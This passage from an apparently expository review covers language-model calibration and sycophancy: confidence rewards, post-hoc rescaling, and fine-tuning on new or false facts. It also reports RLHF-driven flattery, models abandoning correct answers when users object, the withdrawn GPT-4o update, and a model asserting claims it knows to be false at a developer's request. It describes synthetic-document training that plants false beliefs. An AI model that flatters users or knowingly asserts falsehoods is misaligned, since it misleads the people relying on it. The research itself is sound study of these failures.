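| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Every model got worse on both measures. The result for P(True) might not be a sign of damage, since "true" is the best one-word reply to a claim that is 60% likely, and a model trained to give the best reply should nearly always give it. But the best reply to a request for a percentage is "60%", so Wagner and Abend's argument can't explain the rise in the last two columns, which looks like damage to what the models report about truth.

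The damage is to a measure that was already poor, though. The base version of Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.04 with P(True) and 0.52 with percentages, so the model had useful information about the answers that its percentages did not convey. A model's ECE can also rise without its ranking of answers getting worse.

### Confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that models were especially confident in answers that appeared to be their own. They showed each model a question and an answer, putting the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Then they asked for the model's confidence in the answer.

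On MMLU, the six models were more confident when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's, by an average of 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 points with percentages, and 26.8 points when the models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. Calibration was also worse in the assistant's turn, with an ECE 9.8 to 26.1 points higher. The pattern held for school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, where confidence was 7.6 to 22.2 points higher, depending on the method. Sycophancy would have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in whatever the user had written.

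The researchers suggest that a model trusts an answer because it would presumably have given another one if it had been unsure. That inference would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but in the main experiment the researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, one after another, including ones the model would never have picked. The models' confidence in these four answers, only one of which could be right, totaled between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, compared with between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's turn.

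Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident it is. This takes no extra effort, and it lowered the ECE in nearly every comparison. But much of the gain could come from a general drop in confidence. Three of the four options are always wrong, so a model whose confidences add up to 300% will look better calibrated after any general reduction. The researchers generally saw no clear difference between right and wrong answers in how much the confidence changed. The wording may also have contributed to the effect, because the prompt that asked for percentages used "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

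### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not depend on how sure the model was. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful proof. Declining to answer gets the same reward as a mistake, so guessing is always the better strategy. If the model also states its confidence, that figure does not affect the reward, so training does not push the stated confidence to be accurate.

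Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a term for confidence. Their model writes out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as:

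average reward = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. If p is 0.6, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. A model that states p accurately gets an average reward of p², which grows with p, so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

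The second property holds only for some rewards. If the reward were only the Brier term, the model could get the maximum by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Adding the reward for correctness prevents this, but not with every scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, on average, even if the model stated its confidence accurately, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and Damani and colleagues prove that a rule with a limited penalty, such as the Brier score, avoids the problem.

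*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) interprets the same Brier-based reward in terms of a user who accepts an answer only if its confidence reaches some threshold t. An accepted answer scores 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong, and a rejected answer scores zero. The reward equals twice this score averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For example, an answer with a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. The reward therefore favours confidence figures that are useful to both cautious and incautious users.

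Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They also tested the trained models on six other sets of questions, from trivia to graduate-level science. In the table, "classifier" means a second model that they trained on graded answers to estimate whether the first model was right.

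| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

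With the right-or-wrong reward, the ECE equals the share of wrong answers in both halves of the table, and the AUROC is exactly at chance. Both results would follow if the model gave nearly every answer a confidence of about 100%. On HotpotQA, the ECE fell from the base model's level, but only because more of the answers were correct. On the other tests, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse.

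The reward with the Brier score almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, so the stated confidence now gave some indication of which answers were right. The model had learned to reason about its uncertainty before stating a figure, which helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Without that reasoning, its ECE on HotpotQA was only 0.09. A model trained on the right-or-wrong reward and merely told to reason about its uncertainty had an ECE of 0.34.

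On unfamiliar tests, the error was still large after the improvement, at 0.21. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could be highly confident in several answers to the same question even when only one could be right.

### Two disputes about confidence rewards

Later researchers have questioned whether one reward can improve both accuracy and calibration. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, the Brier-based reward improved calibration but left the model less accurate than plain GRPO did. They offer a proof that, for an overconfident model, the step that most improves accuracy conflicts with the step that most improves calibration. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem that the two goals agree at the optimum, because they can still conflict on the way there. But Ma and colleagues treat accuracy as fixed when they derive the step that reduces calibration error, although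 raising accuracy also narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy.

Their remedy is to reward parts of the text separately. They reward the reasoning and the answer for correctness, and the confidence figure for matching both the correctness of that answer and the share of correct answers in its group. Averaged over five mathematics tests, this method matched the accuracy of plain GRPO and beat the Brier-based reward by 4.3 percentage points. The ECE fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128.

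Researchers also disagree about what the models learn. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the Brier-based reward to Qwen3-8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise. The model had apparently lowered its stated confidence until it was right on average, without learning to give lower confidence to wrong answers. Between one mathematics test and a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% but average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

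They blame the figures that models write before this training starts. Three recent models, including Qwen3-8B, stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than one response in twenty, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model actually writes, and the push towards any one figure is:

push = P(figure) × (average reward for that figure − average reward overall)

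Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states its confidence as either "95%" or "60%". The push towards "60%" is about 25 times as strong when the model writes it in half of its responses as when it writes it in one out of a hundred.

Damani and colleagues did see AUROC rise, possibly because they started from a base model, whereas Qwen3-8B already had settled habits from post-training. Wang and colleagues propose breaking these habits before confidence training. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the share of answers that were right and its own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average is still 60%. The model is then trained on equal numbers of examples at every level of confidence, and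 learns the reasoning only from the right answers. With this preparation, five methods of confidence training gave better calibration and AUROC across 16 tests, with similar accuracy.

These methods change what a model reports about truth, not only the likelihood of its answers. But they need training questions with known answers, and the large error that remained on unfamiliar questions suggests that the models partly learn how often they are right on a particular kind of question.

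### Repairing confidence after training

One could argue that the damage hardly matters, because anyone with some answers marked right or wrong can correct a model's confidence scores afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed an early post-trained model's scores with a single temperature setting. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* and similar work treat rescaling on marked answers as the standard for other repairs to match.

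The gains can be dramatic. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini on several labelling tasks. On Humicroedit, a collection of news headlines edited to be funny, its ECE was 0.329. Platt scaling cut this to 0.031. The method passes each score through a curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b, which it fits to marked answers:

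new confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

On another task, about the feeling of control that a text expresses, the ECE fell from 0.624 to 0.005. Yet the Brier scores suggest that the repaired confidence was almost useless for picking out right answers. When the researchers changed only the temperature, the Brier score was 0.251 and the ECE 0.351. Stating 50% every time gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25, so the change had probably moved nearly all the confidence scores to about 50%. An ECE of 0.351 would then put the accuracy at about 15%. A model that is right 15% of the time and always states 15% has a Brier score of 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, and the score with Platt scaling was 0.130. The repaired confidence was accurate on average, but it seems to have been nearly the same for every answer. The same arithmetic gives a similar result for the headlines.

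The reward formula shows another limit of changing the temperature. In the example with two answers, the reward raised the probability of one answer from 40% to 99.0%. A higher temperature can lower it towards 50%, but never below, so it can't restore the base model's preference for the other answer.

Marked answers also help less on questions unlike those they came from. The classifier that Damani and colleagues report can correct more than Platt scaling because it reads the question and the answer and can change the ranking. It cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.07 on HotpotQA but only from 0.46 to 0.24 on the other tests, where its AUROC was 0.58.

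When no marked answers are available, a base model may be used instead to calibrate a post-trained model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts the post-trained model's confidence using that of a base model, which is usually better calibrated. The base model need not come from the same developer. Using Gemma 3 12B as the base model reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had gone through imitation and preference training, ECE fell from 25.2% to 5.4%. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) extends this idea to models trained with GRPO. The adjustment can only be as good as the base model's calibration on the questions at hand, and checking that calibration requires marked answers.

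### Fine-tuning on new and false facts

Developers also fine-tune models to teach them facts, and this can affect answers about other facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 on questions with correct answers and varied how many of the facts were new to it. They counted a fact as new if the model never gave the right answer in repeated attempts before fine-tuning.

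The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. Its mistakes on other questions increased roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones.

Every answer in the training data was true, so the model wasn't copying errors. Each fact it didn't know probably trained it to state something it had no grounds for, and after enough of these examples it may do the same on questions where it should have relied on what it knew. The experiment measured only the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the model would still have recognised its mistakes as doubtful if asked.

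In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied that kind of question for falsehoods. They trained models on many synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, and compared this with putting the claim in the prompt and with editing the model's parameters directly. They tested whether a model used the claim in related tasks, whether it maintained the claim when challenged or after long reasoning, and whether probes found the same internal signs as for facts the model had learned in the ordinary way.

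Training on documents often produced claims that behaved much like ordinary knowledge on these tests, while the other two methods did not. In those cases, training changed much more than the likelihood of a sentence. But falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were fragile, and probes could distinguish them from what the model had learned normally.

By contrast, Tian and Rizoiu's models seldom acted on the false capitals in the guessing game, perhaps because the training text repeated short statements about capitals. Such statements teach a model little about what else would be true if Berlin were the capital of France. Documents written as if a claim were true also describe its consequences, so a model has to learn some of those consequences to predict the text.

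## How does a user's opinion change the answer a model gives?

A user can shift a model's answer without any further training by stating an opinion in the prompt. Some shift is reasonable because people's opinions carry information. Sycophancy is the shift beyond what is reasonable, so measuring it requires some idea of how far the answer should have moved.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. A user who is right 60% of the time on such questions says that the answer is B. This user would say B 40% of the time if A were right, and 60% of the time if B were right. Bayes' rule then gives:

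P(A | user says B) = (0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

The model should therefore still favour A. If its probability for A falls to 30%, the user's remark has reduced the odds on A by a factor of more than nine, instead of 1.5. A fall that large would be justified if the user were right about 90% of the time.

### Two routes to agreement

In ordinary text, a stated view often predicts what comes next. A writer who opens with a political opinion usually goes on to defend it, and replies in a like-minded forum tend to share it. So for a model that has only learned to predict text, agreement can be the more likely continuation.

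Perez and colleagues (2022) tested this with prompts in which a user gives a short biography and some opinions, then asks a two-choice question about politics, philosophy or language research. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. Later, one group found the same tendency in large base versions of Google's PaLM, but a rerun of the language-research questions on OpenAI's base models found little or none.

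A user's opinion also changes the answer through preference training, which favours agreement wherever it is rewarded more. Suppose that before this training a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its responses, and that agreeing responses score 0.2 points higher than corrections. With the penalty β at 0.2, Korbak and colleagues' formula multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2 ÷ 0.2), or about 2.7, so the trained model agrees 40% of the time. If the model had agreed 1% of the time before training, the same difference in reward would raise this to 2.7%.

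*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the general result that agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(reward ÷ β) than corrections. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can raise the average enough, even if most agreeing responses score poorly.

They also work out what kind of human bias produces such a reward. It isn't enough for raters to prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing response wins 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against a tenth, excellent one. What counts under the standard reward model is the average of the log-odds:

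(9 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) + ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99)) ÷ 10 ≈ −0.09

The result is negative, so the learned reward slightly favours correction on average. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person may share the misconception, but they did not test this.

### What raters and reward models prefer

The best-known evidence for the second route comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user tentatively suggested a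 wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most in LLaMA 2 and least in GPT-4. The assistants also often repeated the error when a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, although each of them could name the right poet when asked.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences encourage this behaviour, using 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 label the pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. But no single feature changed the chance that people would prefer a response by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

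The researchers then used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had trained Claude 2 with. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This is partly due to the quality of the responses, because the researchers had selected each agreeing response as the best of 4,096, while the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction did explain the error, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

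Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses made the model less likely to repeat a user's wrong answer or credit a poem to the wrong poet the user had named, but biased feedback and misattributed poems became more common during reinforcement learning. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that earlier training had contributed.

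Shapira and colleagues' measurements help explain the mixed results. For each of many prompts containing a user's false belief, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A reward model can therefore increase or reduce agreement overall, depending on which prompts developers train on.

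A higher score for agreement is also appropriate when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. It reports that the responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Pressure towards unwarranted agreement seems to exist, but only for certain kinds of prompt.

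### Which stage of training adds the most?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes more directly in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by running three tests on three open models after each stage of training. The first test used the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, on which a score of 50% would mean no lean towards the user's opinion. In the second, SycEval, a user disputes a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question with increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the score is the share of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer. The third, ELEPHANT, measures excessive validation and similar behaviour in personal advice.

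| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
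| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Agreement with opinions was well above 50% in the base models, as expected from the first route. Instruction tuning usually added more than preference training did. The biggest increase late in training was in OLMo 3, where a stage that rewards checkable answers raised agreement with opinions by 11.7 points.

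These results are evidence against preference training as the main cause in these models, but they don't rule out an influence from human preferences. Much of the instruction-tuning data came from leading commercial models that had already gone through preference training, so its effects may have reached these models through the examples. All three models are also small, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

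### How far an opinion moves the probabilities

A test that only counts changed answers mixes the strength of the user's influence with how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues separated the two in 13 versions of open models, from base to final release. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probabilities of the answer letters. Their measure of influence, which they call the push, is:

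push = ln(P(own answer) ÷ P(suggested answer)) without the opinion − the same quantity with it

A user's opinion can switch the model to the suggested answer only if its effect is at least as large as the initial lead of the model's own answer.

Within each model, the push differed by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead differed much more. Bayes' rule would prescribe a roughly constant push from a source of fixed reliability. In the example above, the user's opinion adds ln 1.5, or about 0.4, wherever the model starts. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so post-trained models often changed fewer answers even when the push was just as strong. A model can therefore change few answers because it is overconfident, which would also prevent a user from correcting its mistakes.

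In every base model, a professor's statement already shifted the answer further toward the option it named than an unreliable stranger's did. But much of this shift came merely from the option's letter appearing in the prompt. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't indicate which option is right, yet it produced between half and all of the shift that a professor's statement did.

In base models, a professor's or user's opinion added about 1 to the push, on top of this effect of mentioning a letter. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it added between 2 and 4. If a question has four options and people's wrong guesses are spread evenly, pushes of 1, 2 and 4 would be appropriate for people who are right 48%, 71% and 95% of the time, respectively. The comparison is rough because post-training also sharpens a model's probabilities in general, which increases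 both the push and the lead.

Suggestions attributed to a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time" made the named option more likely in every model. This is hard to reconcile with reasonable updating, because a suggestion from someone who is right less often than chance is evidence against the option they name.

### Objections after the model has answered

Yao and colleagues found a different pattern when the user disagreed after the model had answered. The three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held correct answers, and between 6% and 52% of the fifth they held most firmly. This behaviour was already present after instruction tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage of training.

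Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. Post-trained models adopted a wrong answer in 12–52% of cases when "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and in 61–100% when it came in reply to their own answer. Qwen2.5 still gave up its firmest answers much less often than its least firm ones, but OLMo 2 gave up even its firmest answers every time. A model should keep its firmest answers more often than the rest even when a well-informed user objects, so one that gives up all its answers equally often is complying with the user rather than weighing the objection as evidence.

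These findings seem to conflict with the SycEval scores, which were highest in base models. The kind of objection may explain the difference. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of Tülu 3, kept most of its answers when the user only expressed doubt, but switched about half the time when the user named another answer. SycEval's rebuttals support a different answer with justifications and citations, and the same model switched in response to them 59% of the time.

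### Has the estimate changed, or only the report?

When a user favours answer B, a model that would otherwise answer A might come to think B is more likely to be true, or it might write B while still estimating that A is more likely. Wagner and Abend's argument implies that answer probabilities don't show which of these happened, but researchers can ask the model for its estimate.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability of uncertain outcomes, such as how a negotiation would end. They attributed the same opinion either to a named third person or to the user ("I believe"), so any extra shift for the user could not come from the opinion's content. In GPT-4o mini, a third person's belief raised the log-odds by 0.32, and attributing it to the user added 0.08. In Llama 3.2 1B, a third person's belief had almost no effect, but attributing it to the user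 added 1.16, enough to move a 50% estimate to 76%. In Claude Haiku 4.5, attributing it to the user added 0.07. The comparison assumes that the user is no better informed than the third person, which seems fair for these tasks but would not be for a question about the user's own life.

Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for the other probabilities in Bayes' rule and calculated what its answer should have been. The user's opinion usually made a model's error larger if the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and smaller, though only by accident, if it had underreacted. The user's opinion therefore changes the probabilities that models state as well as the answers they choose. Atwell and colleagues make no claim about what happens inside the model, which could change a stated probability just to agree with the user, as it could a stated answer.

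Studies of activations offer some evidence of a change inside the model. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) describes regressions that use a reasoning model's activations at the end of each sentence to predict how strongly it will favour the correct answer over the user's wrong one. The regressions explained 74% of the variation in an 8-billion-parameter model and 48% in the smallest model. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Joswin and colleagues (2026) in which the correct answer became harder to read from a model's hidden layers as the source of a wrong claim became more authoritative.

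The model's shift towards the user's opinion can therefore be detected before it writes its answer, and the second study suggests that this shift partly displaces the correct answer. But activations that predict an answer don't necessarily encode a belief in it. A model that was about to write B, while still rating A as more likely to be true, would also have to represent B somewhere. The model's general knowledge evidently survives, since assistants that repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem could name the right poet in a separate conversation.

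Sometimes a model seems to change only what it says, not what it rates as true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knows to be false if a developer asks it to in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and it judges the harm to be low. The pressure here comes from a developer rather than a user's opinion, but it shows that a model can assert something without rating it as true.

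Training a model to agree might also make its confidence less reliable on questions where nobody has given an opinion. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. On 1,000 exam questions, the model's expected calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which was not a statistically significant increase (p = 0.38). Ordinary fine-tuning on correct trivia answers gave an error of 0.099.

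Despite the paper's title, this is not evidence of a collapse, nor does it show that such training is harmless. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that the model resisted the reward. The exam questions contained no user opinions, so a model could have become much more sycophantic without its results on this test changing.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

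Preference signals from real users contributed to sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and no published experiment had isolated the cause, but it fits Shapira and colleagues' account, in which the outcome depends on whether agreeing with users receives more reward overall than correcting them.

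OpenAI's pre-release tests did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model appeared to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The user trial could hardly have served as an independent check, because asking users what they like has the same bias as a reward built from their ratings.

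### What reduces sycophancy?

Recent models still show the effect, though the rate depends heavily on the test. In the final versions of Yang and colleagues' three open models, it ranges from 43% to 68% on SycEval and from 92% to 94% on opinions. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging or dismissive. A developer that penalised all agreement could make this fault worse, because users are often right.

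Shapira and colleagues derive a narrower penalty, which lowers a response's reward only when it agrees with a false claim. In the example above, where agreement earned 0.2 points too much, subtracting 0.2 from agreeing responses would keep the rate of agreement at 20%. They prove that the best penalty of this kind prevents any increase in agreement with false claims while changing the trained model as little as possible. The proof assumes that such agreement can be detected reliably, and they did not train a model with the penalty. In earlier work they cite, a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when used to select among responses. The penalty also does not remove the agreement a model showed before preference training, which accounted for most of the agreement in Yang and colleagues' models.

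Yang and colleagues therefore recommend changing the training data from the start. They also tried to reduce sycophancy in finished models by subtracting a direction associated with it from the activations. On 20 prompts containing misguided beliefs, this lowered the sycophancy score a judge gave the models by 5 to 11 points out of 100, but only OLMo 3's drop was clearly larger than statistical noise.

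Atwell and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.2 1B on whichever of its own probability estimates best followed Bayes' rule. The extra shift for a user's belief, compared with a third person's, fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift for a third person's belief rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total effect of a user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. After training, the model still shifted a long way towards a stated opinion, but by nearly the same amount whether the opinion was the user's or someone else's.

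A user can avoid much of the problem by asking a question before giving an opinion, and by asking again in a new conversation instead of arguing with the first answer. OpenAI promised training and system prompts that explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when users' ratings look good.

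## Can a model's outputs separate what is true from what is likely?

Wording, familiarity, popular errors, training rewards and the user's opinion all affect how likely a model is to write something. Researchers have tried several methods of removing some of these influences using only the model's outputs, meaning the text it writes and the probabilities it assigns. These methods work least well against errors that the model has learned as firmly as facts.

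### Asking whether a claim is true

P(True) scores a claim by the probability that a model replies "True" when asked whether the claim is true, so the claim's length and phrasing don't directly affect the score. "Bats are blind" and "Bats lack the faculty of sight" have very different probabilities as sentences, but a model that treats them as equivalent should reply "True" to both equally often.

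Some of the probability goes to replies other than "True" and "False", and the amount can vary from claim to claim. A normalised version removes this influence:

normalised P(True) = P("True") ÷ [P("True") + P("False")]

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.30 to "True" and 0.10 to "False" after one claim, and 0.40 to each after another. The raw score for "True" is higher for the second claim, but dividing it by the total for both words gives 0.75 for the first claim and 0.50 for the second, which reverses the order. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared raw and normalised scores on true and false statements in eight languages. Normalising raised the average AUROC from 0.59 to 0.69 and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.34 to 0.21.

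A model's general tendency to reply "True" still affects both versions. If this tendency multiplies the odds of "True" by the same factor for every claim, it distorts calibration but doesn't change the normalised ranking. Popular errors also affect both versions, because a model that has learned the myth that bats are blind will reply "True" to both sentences about bats.

### Asking for a number

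Measuring P(True) requires access to token probabilities or many repeated samples. Stated confidence requires neither, because the model writes its confidence as a number. Stated confidence also avoids the pressure towards a single best answer that Wagner and Abend describe.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested this on five chatbots in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They asked each model for an answer and a probability in the same reply, or for several guesses with a probability for each. For comparison, they estimated semantic confidence and P(True) from repeated samples. The table gives the ECE for two of the models on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA's misconceptions. The figures are best compared only with each other, because the paper's definition of ECE mentions squaring the gaps.

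| Model and method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, semantic confidence | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| ChatGPT, stated, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT, stated, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, semantic confidence | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

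Stated confidence was better calibrated than semantic confidence in every comparison here, though with a single guess Claude 1 did worse on two of the three sets. Asking for four guesses helped most on the harder questions, perhaps because a model that assigns probabilities to four guesses at once is less likely to give each one 90%.

Much of this gain came from rescaling the confidence numbers. On SciQ, asking ChatGPT for four guesses cut its error from 0.234 to 0.065, but fitting one temperature to the single-guess numbers cut it almost as far, to 0.084. A measure of how accuracy changes when only the most confident answers are kept rose slightly, from 0.744 to 0.763. On questions about common misconceptions, the error was still about 0.2 at best.

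Newer models do not reliably state more accurate confidence figures. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. It gave nearly all its answers a figure between 90% and 100%, so the figures are little help in picking out the doubtful ones. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the plain condition and mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the evidence.

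*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 private questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and several did worse than a guesser who knows the odds of guessing right. Two models beat the human tester's Brier score.

The confidence figures that models state also reflect how people write numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), chat models that did not reason before answering stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases. Reasoning models did so in 61.1% of cases, and their figures correlated more strongly with the chance of being right. In one test, stated confidence did not fall as fast as accuracy when the tasks got harder, so overconfidence grew.

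The wording of a model's reasoning can also affect its confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies short word sequences in models' reasoning that contribute to overconfidence. Suppressing these sequences improved calibration more than normal reasoning did.

### Measuring the spread of meanings

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, requires no judgement from the model about its own answer. One samples several answers to the same question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups:

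semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) × ln P(meaning)

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia ten times. The semantic entropy of its answers is zero if they all have the same meaning, and it grows as the answers spread over more meanings.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic confidence | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra ten times, in varied wording | 100% | 0 |
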